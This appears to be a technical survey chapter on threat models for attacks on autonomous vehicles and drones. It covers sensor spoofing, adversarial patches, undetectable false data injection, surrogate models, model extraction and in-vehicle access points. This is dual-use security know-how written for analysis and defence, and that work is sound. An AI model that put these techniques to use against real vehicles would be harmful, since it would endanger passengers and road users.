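# Threat models for attacks on sensor-driven autonomous systems: attacker access and routes of influence

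## How sensor-driven machines work and what a threat model says about them

A driverless car, drone or delivery robot acts on readings from sensors such as cameras, laser scanners, radars and satellite receivers. Software uses the readings to estimate where the machine is and what surrounds it, and more software picks a path and controls the motors. A person who can change the readings may therefore be able to change where the machine goes. For about a decade, security researchers have tested to what extent this is possible, using printed stickers, lasers, radio transmitters, loudspeakers and malicious software on the machine's computers.

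These tests assume different attackers. One needs a poster and a lamp post, while another needs to be running code inside the car already. A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change, and under what limits. Without one, it is hard to know what a successful attack proves.

### From sensor to steering

Sensor-driven machines rely mainly on five kinds of sensor. A camera produces a flat image with rich colour and texture but no direct measure of distance. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. A GNSS receiver uses satellite positioning systems, such as GPS and Galileo, to find the machine's position on the globe. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, from which the machine can estimate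 its own movement for a while if the satellite signal drops out.

Manufacturers combine sensors differently. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on recent Teslas, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system. An attack that fools one camera still has many more sensors to overcome on the Waymo vehicle than on a Tesla.

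The *sensor pipeline* is the chain that runs from the sensors through perception, fusion, tracking, prediction and planning to control. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a useful example because it documents the messages that pass between its stages. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* describes the default version, which keeps the stages separate. The sensing stage prepares the raw data, for example by merging the point clouds from all the LiDARs into one. Localisation then works out the car's position, orientation and speed. In Autoware's *Node diagram*, this stage matches LiDAR points against a stored map and also uses GNSS, the IMU and the vehicle's own speed reading.

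Perception receives the point cloud, the camera images, the maps and the car's position, plus radar detections in some configurations. It detects objects, tracks them over time and predicts where they will go. According to Autoware's *Perception*, each object leaves this stage with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle and so on), a shape, a probability that it exists, a speed and a set of likely paths. The stage also passes on the colours of traffic lights, a grid showing which patches of ground hold an obstacle or are out of view, and every LiDAR point that does not belong to the ground. These points have no class, but they matter for security because the planner can still use them to avoid a vehicle that the object detector misses.

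Autoware's *Planning* describes a planner that combines all of this with the map and the route to produce a trajectory, a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration for each. A validator checks the trajectory, and a control component turns it into steering, throttle and braking commands.

The system has to combine data from several sensors into one estimate, a step called *sensor fusion*. Gupta and Passerone point out that the stage at which this happens matters. If the system merges raw data or learned features early, an error in one sensor can spread into the shared estimate before anything has checked it. If the software for each sensor produces its own result first, the system can compare the results, but it loses some of the benefit of analyzing all the data together.

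In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) identify the basic weakness of this arrangement, which is that every module relies on the previous module's output being correct. Current commercial cars are somewhat better protected than this suggests. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that compares every proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. But this check depends on an accurate picture of the scene, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the same model that proposes trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the validator has no independent view of the road, it could approve a lawful plan for a road that wrongly appears empty.

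Waymo's design also lacks clear boundaries between stages. One learned component fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Some developers go further and combine the stages in a single network. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes such networks, which turn sensor data into a trajectory without explicitly detecting traffic lights or lanes. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, excludes these end-to-end systems, so its findings about how errors travel from module to module may not apply to them.

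Drones and ground robots follow the same general plan as driverless cars but have different weak points. Zhang and colleagues note that driverless cars need to know which lane they are in, so they rely on detailed maps and several fused sensors, and they track and predict the traffic around them. Ground robots and drones mostly work in places without lanes. They estimate their movement from IMUs, and ground robots also use wheel rotation. Cameras or LiDAR often supplement these estimates. Both steer around obstacles as they appear.

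A drone also has to keep itself upright. Zhang and colleagues say the innermost control loop in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, typically runs 400 times a second. That loop depends heavily on the IMU, so a false rotation reading can affect the motors within a few milliseconds. A phantom car in front of a robotaxi has to get through detection, tracking, prediction and planning before it can affect how the robotaxi drives.

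### The fields of a threat model

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. Papers on sensor attacks usually use the term for the attack side only. A complete threat model in this narrower sense has seven fields.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning divides attackers' **goals** into denying a service, making a system produce wrong outputs and extracting private information. Only the first two matter much for attacks on sensor-driven systems. Jamming drowns out the real signal so that a sensor reports nothing useful, while spoofing feeds the sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. The attacker may aim for an error in one component, such as making a detector miss a sign, or for a *system-level success*, such as making the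 car drive through the junction. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the victim's car to drive normally to the wrong destination rather than crash.

**Knowledge** is what the attacker has learned about the target's design beforehand. **Reading access** is what the attacker can observe during the attack. The two should be kept separate, though people often confuse them. In one of Sun and colleagues' settings, the attacker has the driving model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. However, the attacker cannot see the victim's live outputs or planned route, and has to guess them by watching the car from outside.

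**Writing access** is what the attacker can change, such as a road surface, a radio signal, or a message on an internal network. **Equipment** ranges from a printer to a calibrated laser. **Place and time** are where the attacker must be and for how long. The timing can be tight. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker controls one of several cars that share sensor data by radio, and must fabricate and send false data within a single sensing cycle, without seeing what the other cars are sensing at that moment.

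**Limits** are whatever else holds the attacker back, such as the need to avoid notice, the available computing power or the laws of physics.

### How much the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the target's internal design, which for NIST includes the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing of the design but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture without the learned weights, or the weights without the training data. NIST acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong, but researchers use them to test a system and its defences against the worst case.

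The same label can describe different amounts of knowledge, though. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) defines the levels twice, once for the model and once for the whole system. An attacker with white-box knowledge of a model has its code and training data, while one with white-box knowledge of the system has everything, including the source code and hardware specifications. An attacker can therefore have white-box knowledge of the object detector but only black-box knowledge of the car. The attacker in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* is close to this, with full knowledge of the perception model but none of the tracking, prediction and planning behind it.

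Researchers also use these terms differently. Sun and colleagues call an attacker who has the victim's model weights grey-box, whereas Khan and colleagues' example of a grey-box attacker knows the architecture but lacks the weights. It is safer to rely on a paper's stated assumptions about the attacker than on the label.

### Three routes of influence

An attacker can act on data inside the machine, on things in the scene, or on the signals that reach the sensors. These routes differ in where the false information enters.

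*Onboard access* is the ability to read or change data inside the machine, on its networks or its computers. An attacker with this access does not need to tamper with the sensors. For example, if the camera correctly records a stop sign, the attacker can remove the sign from the image before the perception software receives it.

An attacker can place a sticker or a strangely shaped object in the scene. The sensor measures it accurately, and the error occurs when a model interprets the measurement. An attacker can also aim signals at a sensor to corrupt the measurement itself. For instance, a well-timed laser pulse makes a LiDAR record a point where there is nothing. An *outsider*, meaning an attacker without onboard access, is limited to these two routes.

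The distinction matters most for defence. Authenticating messages on the car's internal network can stop an attacker from altering an image in transit, but it can't stop an attack that uses a poster, because the camera's image of the poster is authentic.

Gupta and Passerone classify access differently, as physical, remote or privileged, and their physical access covers both moving objects around and interfering with an exposed sensor. Projected images are harder to classify. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) treats false lane lines projected onto the road as a change to the environment, while Khan and colleagues class a picture projected onto a traffic sign as a signal. The label matters little as long as the threat model specifies where the projector has to stand.

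### Why an attack differs from bad weather

Fog hides vehicles from cameras, and sensors can fail without an attack. Gupta and Passerone treat weather, lighting and blocked views as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. A car built to handle fog and faults also has some protection against attackers, since it can already slow down when data goes missing. That protection is limited because an attacker can choose the most harmful input and time it for the worst moment, while fog arrives regardless of what the car is doing.

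Attacks undermine the usual way of calculating safety. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a camera misses a parked vehicle in one frame out of a thousand, that a LiDAR does so equally often, and that the two failures are independent. Both then miss it in one frame out of a million. That figure doesn't apply if an attacker can disturb both sensors at once, because the failures are no longer independent. A long record of safe driving also doesn't show that the system can withstand an attack if the harmful input is one that ordinary roads never produce.

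Unlike fog, attackers have to be present or have gained access beforehand, and they can be caught. Their interference also has to have a real effect. Zhang and colleagues rate injected errors partly by whether they stand out from benign faults. In their lowest category, the error is unobservable or looks like an ordinary fault, and the machine's normal tolerance may be enough to absorb it.

### One junction, two attackers

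Suppose a driverless car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h. There is a stop sign at the roadside, a white line across the lane, and a stationary vehicle blocking the lane just beyond the line. The camera records a red octagon and the back of a vehicle. The LiDAR returns a few points from the sign and a dense cluster from the vehicle. The radar detects a large reflector, which the software identifies as stationary after allowing for the car's own speed. GNSS, the IMU and the map together place the car some distance short of the line.

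The sign and the vehicle are different kinds of target in Autoware's default system, which relies on its map for the sign but has to detect the vehicle live because the map does not include it. The system's perception outputs include traffic lights but not stop signs. Autoware's *Stop Line* describes a module that stops the car when its lane has a stop line, and according to Autoware's map requirements, this module uses only lines that the map links to a stop sign. Covering the real sign would therefore not affect this car, but corrupting its estimate of its own position might make it stop in the wrong place. A car without such a map would depend on its cameras to detect the sign. Waymo's cars use maps as one input among several, and Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of what its onboard computer must handle in real time.

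A *hiding attack*, which makes a real object go undetected, has to last long enough to cause a collision. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. It needs about 32 metres to stop with gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, and about 12 metres with emergency braking at 8. The attack therefore has to work at least from 32 metres away until the car is 12 metres from the object. The car covers that distance in about a second and a half, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 43 frames.

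The table gives the seven fields for two attackers at this junction. Some assumptions about the outsider come from Sun and colleagues' black-box setting, and some about the attacker with onboard access come from Nguyen and colleagues.

| Field | Outsider at the roadside | Attacker with onboard access |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car fails to stop for the line or for the vehicle | The same |
| Knowledge | Black-box: the make and model of the car, and whatever its maker has published | White-box for the perception model, grey-box for the rest |
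| Reading access | The car's visible movements; no live outputs, no planned route | Images, detections and position estimates as they pass through the computers |
| Writing access | Objects near the junction and signals that reach the sensors | Data passing between sensors, perception and control; no physical access to the hardware |
| Equipment | Whatever fits at the roadside or in a parked van | Software on the car's own computers or network |
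| Place and time | This junction, within range of the sensors, for the few seconds of the approach | Any road, at any moment, for as long as the access lasts |
| Limits | Distance, angle, weather, passers-by, one try per approach | Must keep pace with the car's processing and avoid its monitors |

On paper, an attacker with onboard access can do far more to the car than an outsider, but only the onboard attacker needs a break-in first. Nguyen and colleagues use what they call a "post-compromise" model, in which they assume the break-in has already happened and measure the damage that follows. They tested small single-camera research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres a second, with default security settings and no special defences.

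## What attackers are assumed to know and control

The two attackers at the junction want the same outcome, but one of them knows more, sees more and can change more than the other. Control engineers, who study machines that act on measurements, have worked out how much each of these advantages helps an attacker. Their results are fairly exact because the systems they analyse follow known equations. Researchers who study how to fool neural networks have mostly worked separately, and they often assume the attacker knows a great deal without asking how anyone would learn it.

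### Three attacker resources

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three resources. *System knowledge* is what the attacker knows beforehand about the physical process, its controller and its alarm. *Disclosure resources* are the sensor readings and commands the attacker can read during the attack. *Disruption resources* are the readings and commands the attacker can falsify or block, plus any direct interference with the process. In threat-model terms, the last two are reading access and writing access.

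In the framework, the attack at time k is aₖ = g(K, Iₖ), where K is the attacker's prior knowledge, Iₖ is everything the attacker has read up to time k, and g is the attacker's plan for turning K and Iₖ into false data. The attacker's write access determines which readings or commands aₖ can change.

The attacker succeeds by driving the system out of its safe states without setting off the alarm. The alarm compares sensor readings with the predictions of a process model and goes off when the difference, called the *residual*, exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose a threshold that ordinary noise rarely crosses, so a small error introduced by the attacker can go undetected.

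| Attack | Prior knowledge | What the attacker reads | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Sensor readings or commands | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | Nothing | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | The channels to be falsified later | The same channels |
| Zero-dynamics | A perfect model of the process | Nothing | Commands to the motors or valves |
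| Bias injection | A partial model | Nothing live | Some readings or commands |
| Covert | Everything | All channels | All channels |

Jamming is a form of denial of service, and it requires less from the attacker than any other attack that does damage. It is also easy to notice, although operators may mistake it for a bad connection. Teixeira and colleagues cite a result showing that if the process and its controller would stay stable on their own with the sensor link cut, randomly blocking readings can't make them unstable as long as some readings still get through. A stable system can still be unsafe, as when a car rolls smoothly through a stop line.

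A replay attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back later to hide what is actually happening. One mode of the Stuxnet malware, which attacked industrial control systems, worked this way. The attacker needs no model of the process because the recording already looks normal. But if the attacker controls only some of the sensors, the recording may contradict live readings from the others, and avoiding this requires knowing how the process behaves.

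A zero-dynamics attacker reads no data from the system but needs a perfect model of it. The attacker sends false commands whose effects cancel out at every sensor, so the process drifts while the readings look normal. The attack does serious harm only if this hidden drift grows over time.

In a bias injection attack, the attacker adds a constant error, phasing it in slowly so that the change doesn't trip the alarm. Teixeira and colleagues point out that an attacker with only limited knowledge can push a system into an unsafe state this way. They staged four of their attack scenarios on a laboratory process with four tanks, controlled over a wireless network.

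Knowledge and reading access can partly replace each other, since an attacker who can predict a reading doesn't need to see it. Neither can replace writing access, because an eavesdropper can't affect where a car goes, however much they know about it.

### An error that leaves no trace

The alarm in this framework relies on false data being inconsistent with the rest of the data. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker with enough knowledge and write access can keep the false data consistent.

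A grid's control centre can't measure everything it wants to know, so it calculates the state of the grid from meter readings. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues use, the relationship is

z = Hx + e

where x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings and e is the ordinary error of the meters. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. There are normally more readings than unknowns, and the spare ones make checking possible.

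The control centre picks the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more precise meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights. It then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. If the size of the residual is above a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

Now let the attacker choose an error c to plant in the estimate, and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

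(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW multiplied by H gives the identity matrix, which leaves c as it is. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old residual. The estimate has moved by c and the test result hasn't changed at all. A stricter threshold wouldn't help. The false readings are the ones that honest meters would have produced if the true state had been x + c, so nothing in the readings distinguishes the two cases. The control centre would need information from somewhere else.

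The attacker doesn't always need to control the whole grid, because an error in one unknown quantity affects only the meters that depend on it. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that 10 meters were enough in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one such quantity. They also studied a looser version of the attack, in which the false readings are not perfectly consistent but the inconsistency stays within the tolerance for ordinary meter error.

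Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally known only to the control centre. They also note that many of the meters are in protected substations, that an experienced operator might notice something is wrong, and that the linear model is less accurate for large grids.

### Three sensors and one distance

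The same algebra applies to the car at the junction. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the stationary vehicle is 30 metres ahead, and that the camera, the LiDAR and the radar each provide one estimate of that distance. The distance is the only unknown, and H is a column of three ones. If the car weights the sensors equally, the best-fitting distance is the average of the three estimates. An attacker wants the vehicle to seem 12 metres farther away.

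| Altered sensors | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Average | Middle reading | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.14 |
| Camera | 42.1 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 9.9 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 42.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| All three | 42.1 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.14 |

If an attacker alters only the camera, the residual is about 70 times its normal size. The LiDAR and radar still agree, so the car gets the right answer if it discards the camera's reading or takes the middle of the three readings.

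When the attacker alters the camera and the LiDAR so that they agree, the residual is the same size as before. The car can still detect a fault, but a majority vote now discards the radar, the only unaltered sensor. When all three sensors are altered consistently, the residual returns to 0.14 and gives no sign of the attack. This is the case a = Hc, with c = 12 metres.

If the false offset lasts throughout braking, a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes evenly to stop within 42 metres is still moving at about 27 km/h after 30 metres.

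Noticing an attack is therefore easier than correcting for it. With two sensors altered, the car can't work out the true distance, but it can detect that its sensors disagree and slow down. That prevents this collision, though it also lets the attacker slow the car at will.

### The half-of-sensors limit

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that a similar limit holds for linear systems in general, including those whose sensors measure different things. If an attacker can corrupt half or more of the sensors, no method can guarantee recovery of the true state, however long the measurements continue.

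Suppose the machine could be in either of two states, A or B, and only some of its sensors respond differently to the two. If the attacker can corrupt half of those sensors, the same readings can arise in two ways. The true state could be A, with the attacker making half of the distinguishing sensors report B, or it could be B, with the attacker making the other half report A. The computer receives identical data in both cases, so it can't determine the true state.

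A system can correct for q corrupted sensors only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2q sensors each give different readings at some point in time. A system with p sensors can't meet this condition if q is p/2 or more. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems can correct for ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ corrupted sensors, the largest whole number below p/2. This means one out of three or four sensors, and two out of five or six.

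"Almost all" has a precise mathematical meaning here, and vehicles can easily be among the exceptions. Autoware's localisation uses four sources: LiDAR matched against a map, GNSS, the IMU and the vehicle's speed reading. By the condition above, it can't correct for even one corrupted source, although the formula would allow one. Suppose two states differ only in that the car is two metres farther to the left. The IMU and the speed reading are the same in both, because they register only the car's motion. Only the LiDAR matching and GNSS differ, and if one of them is corrupted, the other two sources can't be used to tell which is right.

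In practice the car also keeps a record of its recent position, which helps to expose a sudden jump. Fawzi and colleagues note that such prior knowledge could be used, but their theorem assumes none. The record helps less against an error that grows slowly, because IMU and speed errors also accumulate.

The number of sensors an attacker controls also depends on how the attacker reaches them. Fawzi and colleagues treat a corrupted link from a sensor as a corrupted sensor. If 13 cameras send their images through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer controls 13 sensors. An outsider with a poster can produce a similar result without corrupting any sensor, because every camera that sees the poster feeds the same perception model and may lead it to the same mistake. Counting devices therefore overstates how well protected a car is, and it would be better to count the sensors that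 a single attack can't reach together.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can make a corrupted sensor report anything. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still makes that assumption and also assumes a fixed limit on the number of attacked sensors. An attacker using a real laser or radio transmitter has less control over what a sensor reports.

### What machine-learning studies assume

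These results apply where readings are numbers with a known relation to the machine's state, as in positioning and tracking. No simple matrix H can describe a neural network that detects stop signs in images. Attackers targeting such networks benefit instead from knowing the network's architecture and weights.

The weights let the attacker calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the network's output. The attacker can then use it to improve a pattern step by step. Without the gradient, the attacker has to test patterns on the target or compute them using a different network.

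Khan and colleagues classified the 48 studies they reviewed, published between 2019 and 2025, by the knowledge the attacker needs. They conclude that black-box attacks are "largely confined to camera systems", while attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box assumptions. They explain that a camera's input is more practical to manipulate. They also found that in 41 of the 48 studies the attacker alters the input to the sensors rather than the later processing, so most of these attackers have some inside knowledge but influence the system from outside.

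The conclusion about cameras is too strong as a rule about what is possible. Zhang and colleagues describe both white-box and black-box radar spoofing. In the black-box form, the attacker doesn't know the victim's waveform in advance, but listens to the radar's transmissions, estimates the pattern and predicts what comes next. Khan and colleagues' own collection includes a LiDAR counterexample, a 2022 paper by Hallyburton and colleagues, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack manipulates only the LiDAR. Khan and colleagues file it under sensor fusion, so it doesn't count against their finding about LiDAR.

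Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "knowledge". For a camera attack, black-box usually means that the attacker lacks the network's weights. For radar spoofing, Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker lacks the waveform. Unlike the weights, which a car never broadcasts, the waveform has to be broadcast for the radar to work. An attacker who can produce a convincing false echo may not need to know anything about the software behind the radar. So the survey probably describes fairly well what researchers have chosen to study, but it is weak evidence that a radar is safe from an attacker without inside information.

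An attacker may also be assumed to know how the sensors are positioned relative to each other. Khan and colleagues propose an attack that creates the same phantom pedestrian in both camera and LiDAR data. Their grey-box attacker has no access to the weights or firmware, but needs to know roughly how the two sensors line up so that the false image and the false points appear in the same place. This is another form of the requirement a = Hc, because the attacker must know how each sensor measures the scene to make the errors agree.

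### Four requirements and the doubts about them

In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) asked whether attackers could meet the conditions that researchers take for granted. They reviewed 14 attacks on tasks such as road-sign recognition, LiDAR detection and object tracking, and identified four common requirements, at least one of which applies to each attack.

In some attacks, the attacker needs the **model parameters** to calculate gradients. Marchiori and colleagues consider this access unrealistic in many cases because manufacturers guard their models closely. They have similar doubts about access to the training data.

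Other attacks need only the model's output. The attacker submits an image, sees the result, adjusts the image and repeats. Researchers call this black-box, but the attacker still needs a model to query. Marchiori and colleagues note that the attacker would need to own the target vehicle's recognition model.

A third group of attacks requires **direct input**, meaning that the attacker changes the image after the camera captures it. Very faint changes spread across a whole image can fool a neural network, but nobody can apply them to a real street sign without reprinting it. The attacker would need onboard access, which depends on flaws in the car's internal network.

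**Physical implementation**, such as a patch on a sign, requires no break-in. Marchiori and colleagues consider this more realistic but object that the attacker must know which road the target will take and place the patch carefully, and that weather and lighting can spoil the result.

These doubts vary in strength. Needing to know the road is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to harm a particular passenger, but hardly for one who would be satisfied with any car of a common model and can wait on a busy road. Marchiori and colleagues also argue that tampering with sensor data in real time is hard because it takes physical access to the vehicle. Rewiring a sensor does require that access, but lasers and radio transmitters can act on a sensor from outside. The strength of their doubts about model parameters and output depends on how well manufacturers keep these secret.

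Marchiori and colleagues add that a lack of knowledge hinders some of an attacker's goals more than others. An attacker who knows little will struggle to make a car mistake one particular sign for another, but may still be able to disrupt the car. The researchers expect disruption to become easier as cars automate more of their driving. Their argument is consistent with the control-theory account, in which denial of service requires no knowledge.

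### How attackers learn about a system

An attacker who lacks the target's model can build or download another model that does the same job. The attacker uses the gradient of this *surrogate model* to compute a pattern and hopes that the pattern will also work on the target, which is called *transfer*. Transfer is possible because networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to learn similar features, but a given pattern may not transfer.

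In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to make a simulated car mistake a flower pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts for a stop sign. They computed the pattern on YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, using 1,517 images from five simulated towns. They then tested it on a different system, a driving agent called Transfuser++.

The pattern transferred to the other model. When it replaced a real stop sign on a signpost, the car stopped much as it would for the real sign. It was much less effective on T-shirts. A single pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in 10 runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of it and walked along with the car stopped it in up to half of the runs. The small size of the T-shirts and the short time in view seem to have been bigger obstacles than the switch to another model.

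The attacker in that test did, however, know about the target's camera. The researchers configured their own camera to match the one that recorded the benchmark dataset used for the target agent, so the surrogate's images closely resembled what the target would see. They therefore call the attack black-box for the model but grey-box for the system. Someone attacking a commercial car would have to find out about its cameras or guess.

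Marchiori and colleagues are sceptical of surrogates, citing earlier work in which patterns computed on a surrogate often did worse than simple image changes that use no gradient. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that black-box variants of attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. Researchers have to test patterns on commercial cars to learn how well they transfer.

A second way to learn about the target is to buy one. An attacker could park a Tesla in front of a series of posters and watch how it responds. This only partly satisfies the model-output requirement, because the owner sees what the car displays or does but not the probabilities behind it. Each attempt also takes far longer than submitting an image to a model on a computer. Robotaxis are harder to study this way because companies such as Waymo run their own fleets and don't sell the cars to the public. An attacker can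 ride in one or watch it from the pavement, but can't keep it for weeks of private testing.

An attacker who watches a private model's inputs and outputs can also use them to reconstruct the model closely enough to use the copy, which is called *model extraction*. *Play the Imitation Game*, a 2022 paper in Khan and colleagues' collection, applies this to the software that works out a driverless car's position. The copy is a much closer surrogate for the target than a generic model would be.

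Some developers publish their software, so attackers don't need to reconstruct it. Autoware's code and documentation are public, as are those of Baidu's Apollo and openpilot, which several studies in Khan and colleagues' survey use for testing. An attacker targeting a vehicle that runs unmodified open-source software has close to white-box knowledge of it. Publication also lets outsiders find and report flaws and repeat the studies. But results from these systems apply less to a company that has written its own software and trained its own networks.

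Finally, an attacker can take the hardware apart. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They gained full control of the computer by disturbing its power supply, and could copy software and stored data from it. The method requires physical possession of the computer, so it can't be used against a passing car. But an attacker could still use what they learn from one car to attack another, since cars of the same model generally run the same software.

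That possibility weakens Marchiori and colleagues' first doubt. A manufacturer can restrict access to its servers, but it gives every customer a working copy of the model. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips make that copy harder to read, but an attacker has to extract it only once per software version. Frequent updates help because they make an extracted model out of date, although a pattern computed on the old version may still work against the new one.

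### Knowledge that comes too late

An attacker can collect all the knowledge described so far in advance, but live data from the victim is much harder to get. A study can easily assume access to such data, as the 2021 paper *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (FLAT) does.

A moving car's position changes during each LiDAR scan, so software corrects the scan using the car's estimated motion, which may depend on GNSS. In FLAT, the attacker sends false GNSS signals so that this correction distorts the point cloud and the detector makes mistakes. The LiDAR itself works normally, and the attacker doesn't have to aim anything at it.

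The attacker needs a distortion that will fool the detector, and FLAT computes it from the victim's own LiDAR scan. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a remote attacker would have that scan, so they doubt that the attack is feasible. In the terms of Teixeira and colleagues, the attacker has an insider's access to read data but only an outsider's access to write it. Someone who had broken into the car to read its LiDAR data might well be able to alter that data too, and would then have little need to spoof satellite signals.

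An attacker without access to the victim's scan could try to estimate it by driving nearby with another LiDAR. But the second LiDAR would view the scene from a different position, and the attacker would still have to finish the calculation before the scene changed. FLAT is good evidence that position errors can spread into object detection, but it is weak evidence of what someone with a radio transmitter could do to a passing car until a version works without the victim's scan.

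### Worst case or forecast

Despite these doubts, many studies still assume full knowledge, and there are good reasons to do so when designing a defence. A manufacturer can't easily tell whether its model has leaked, and a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance could fail across a whole fleet as soon as it does. White-box tests are also quicker because the researcher doesn't have to spend months reconstructing a model before looking for its weaknesses.

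A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful input exists, and a less informed attacker might find the same input by transfer or by luck. If the attack fails, a different method might still find one, so a defender who wants reassurance needs either a mathematical guarantee, like the one that holds when fewer than half of the sensors are compromised, or repeated failures by attackers who know about the defence and have tried to get around it.

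The success of a white-box attack is a poor predictor of harm on the road, which also depends on whether anyone would obtain the knowledge the attack requires, whether that knowledge would still be current, and whether the attack would work outside the laboratory. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a known model could have almost any success rate against an unknown one.

Many studies also fall short as worst-case tests, because they combine a very well-informed attacker with a simplified target. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. An attacker who has complete knowledge of a camera's detector, and is tested against that detector alone, knows more than most real attackers and has a target that is easier to attack than most robotaxis. Both assumptions make the attack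 easier, so the result exaggerates what a typical attacker could do. It also doesn't show what a fully informed attacker could do to the whole car, because nobody tried to defeat the other sensors.

Reporting the same attack at several levels of attacker knowledge would be more informative. If the attack works almost as well through a surrogate model as with the real weights, keeping the weights secret protects very little, and the manufacturer should spend its effort elsewhere. If the attack fails without the weights, secrecy does protect the system, and protecting the hardware against weight extraction becomes a safety measure.

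## Reaching the sensor data inside the machine

An attacker who has extracted the driving model from one car still needs access to another car to change its data. The equations for false data include this access as a single assumption, that the attacker can alter some of the readings. Inside a vehicle, the readings travel along cables, through chips and between programs, and an attacker needs a different kind of break-in to reach each of these. Most of the well-known car hacks did not reach the camera images.

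### The path of one camera frame

The small research vehicles that Nguyen and colleagues attacked have a simple pipeline. The camera captures 640 by 480 pixel images 30 times a second. Software keeps the bottom half of each image, which shows the road, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a neural network. The network outputs the coordinates of a point on the road to aim for. A controller turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering command, and the vertical coordinate influences the speed. The motors receive a new command every 50 milliseconds, and the whole process from camera to wheels must take no more than 100 milliseconds.

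A commercial car has more cameras, networks and computers, but an attacker could interfere at much the same points.

| Point | What an attacker could do there | Access it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Link from camera to computer | Read or replace the raw images | Hands on the cable or the camera, or control of the software inside the camera |
| In-vehicle network | Read or forge messages between computers, such as speeds and steering commands | A device attached to the wiring, or control of a computer already on the network |
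| Driving computer | Read or change images, detections and the model itself | Code running on that computer with high privileges |
| Middleware, the software that carries messages between programs | Read or publish images, detections and commands | A program on the computer, or any device on the local network if the middleware accepts outside connections |
| Update channel | Replace the software or the model | The maker's signing key or build system, or a flaw in the car's checks |
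| Cloud service | Read uploaded data, or send the remote commands that the service supports | A stolen account or a flaw in the server, with no need to go near the car |

The CAN bus, the shared message network that links a vehicle's control computers, is the usual target in car hacking, but it is too slow for video. Uncompressed, even the research vehicle's small images come to

640 × 480 pixels × 24 bits × 30 frames ≈ 221 million bits per second

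and classic CAN carries at most 1 million. Cameras therefore use dedicated cables or a faster network such as Ethernet, and an attacker on the CAN bus has no frames to rewrite. The bus does carry other sensor readings, including wheel speeds, steering angle and, in many cars, the radar's list of detected objects. Commands to the brakes and steering often travel on it as well.

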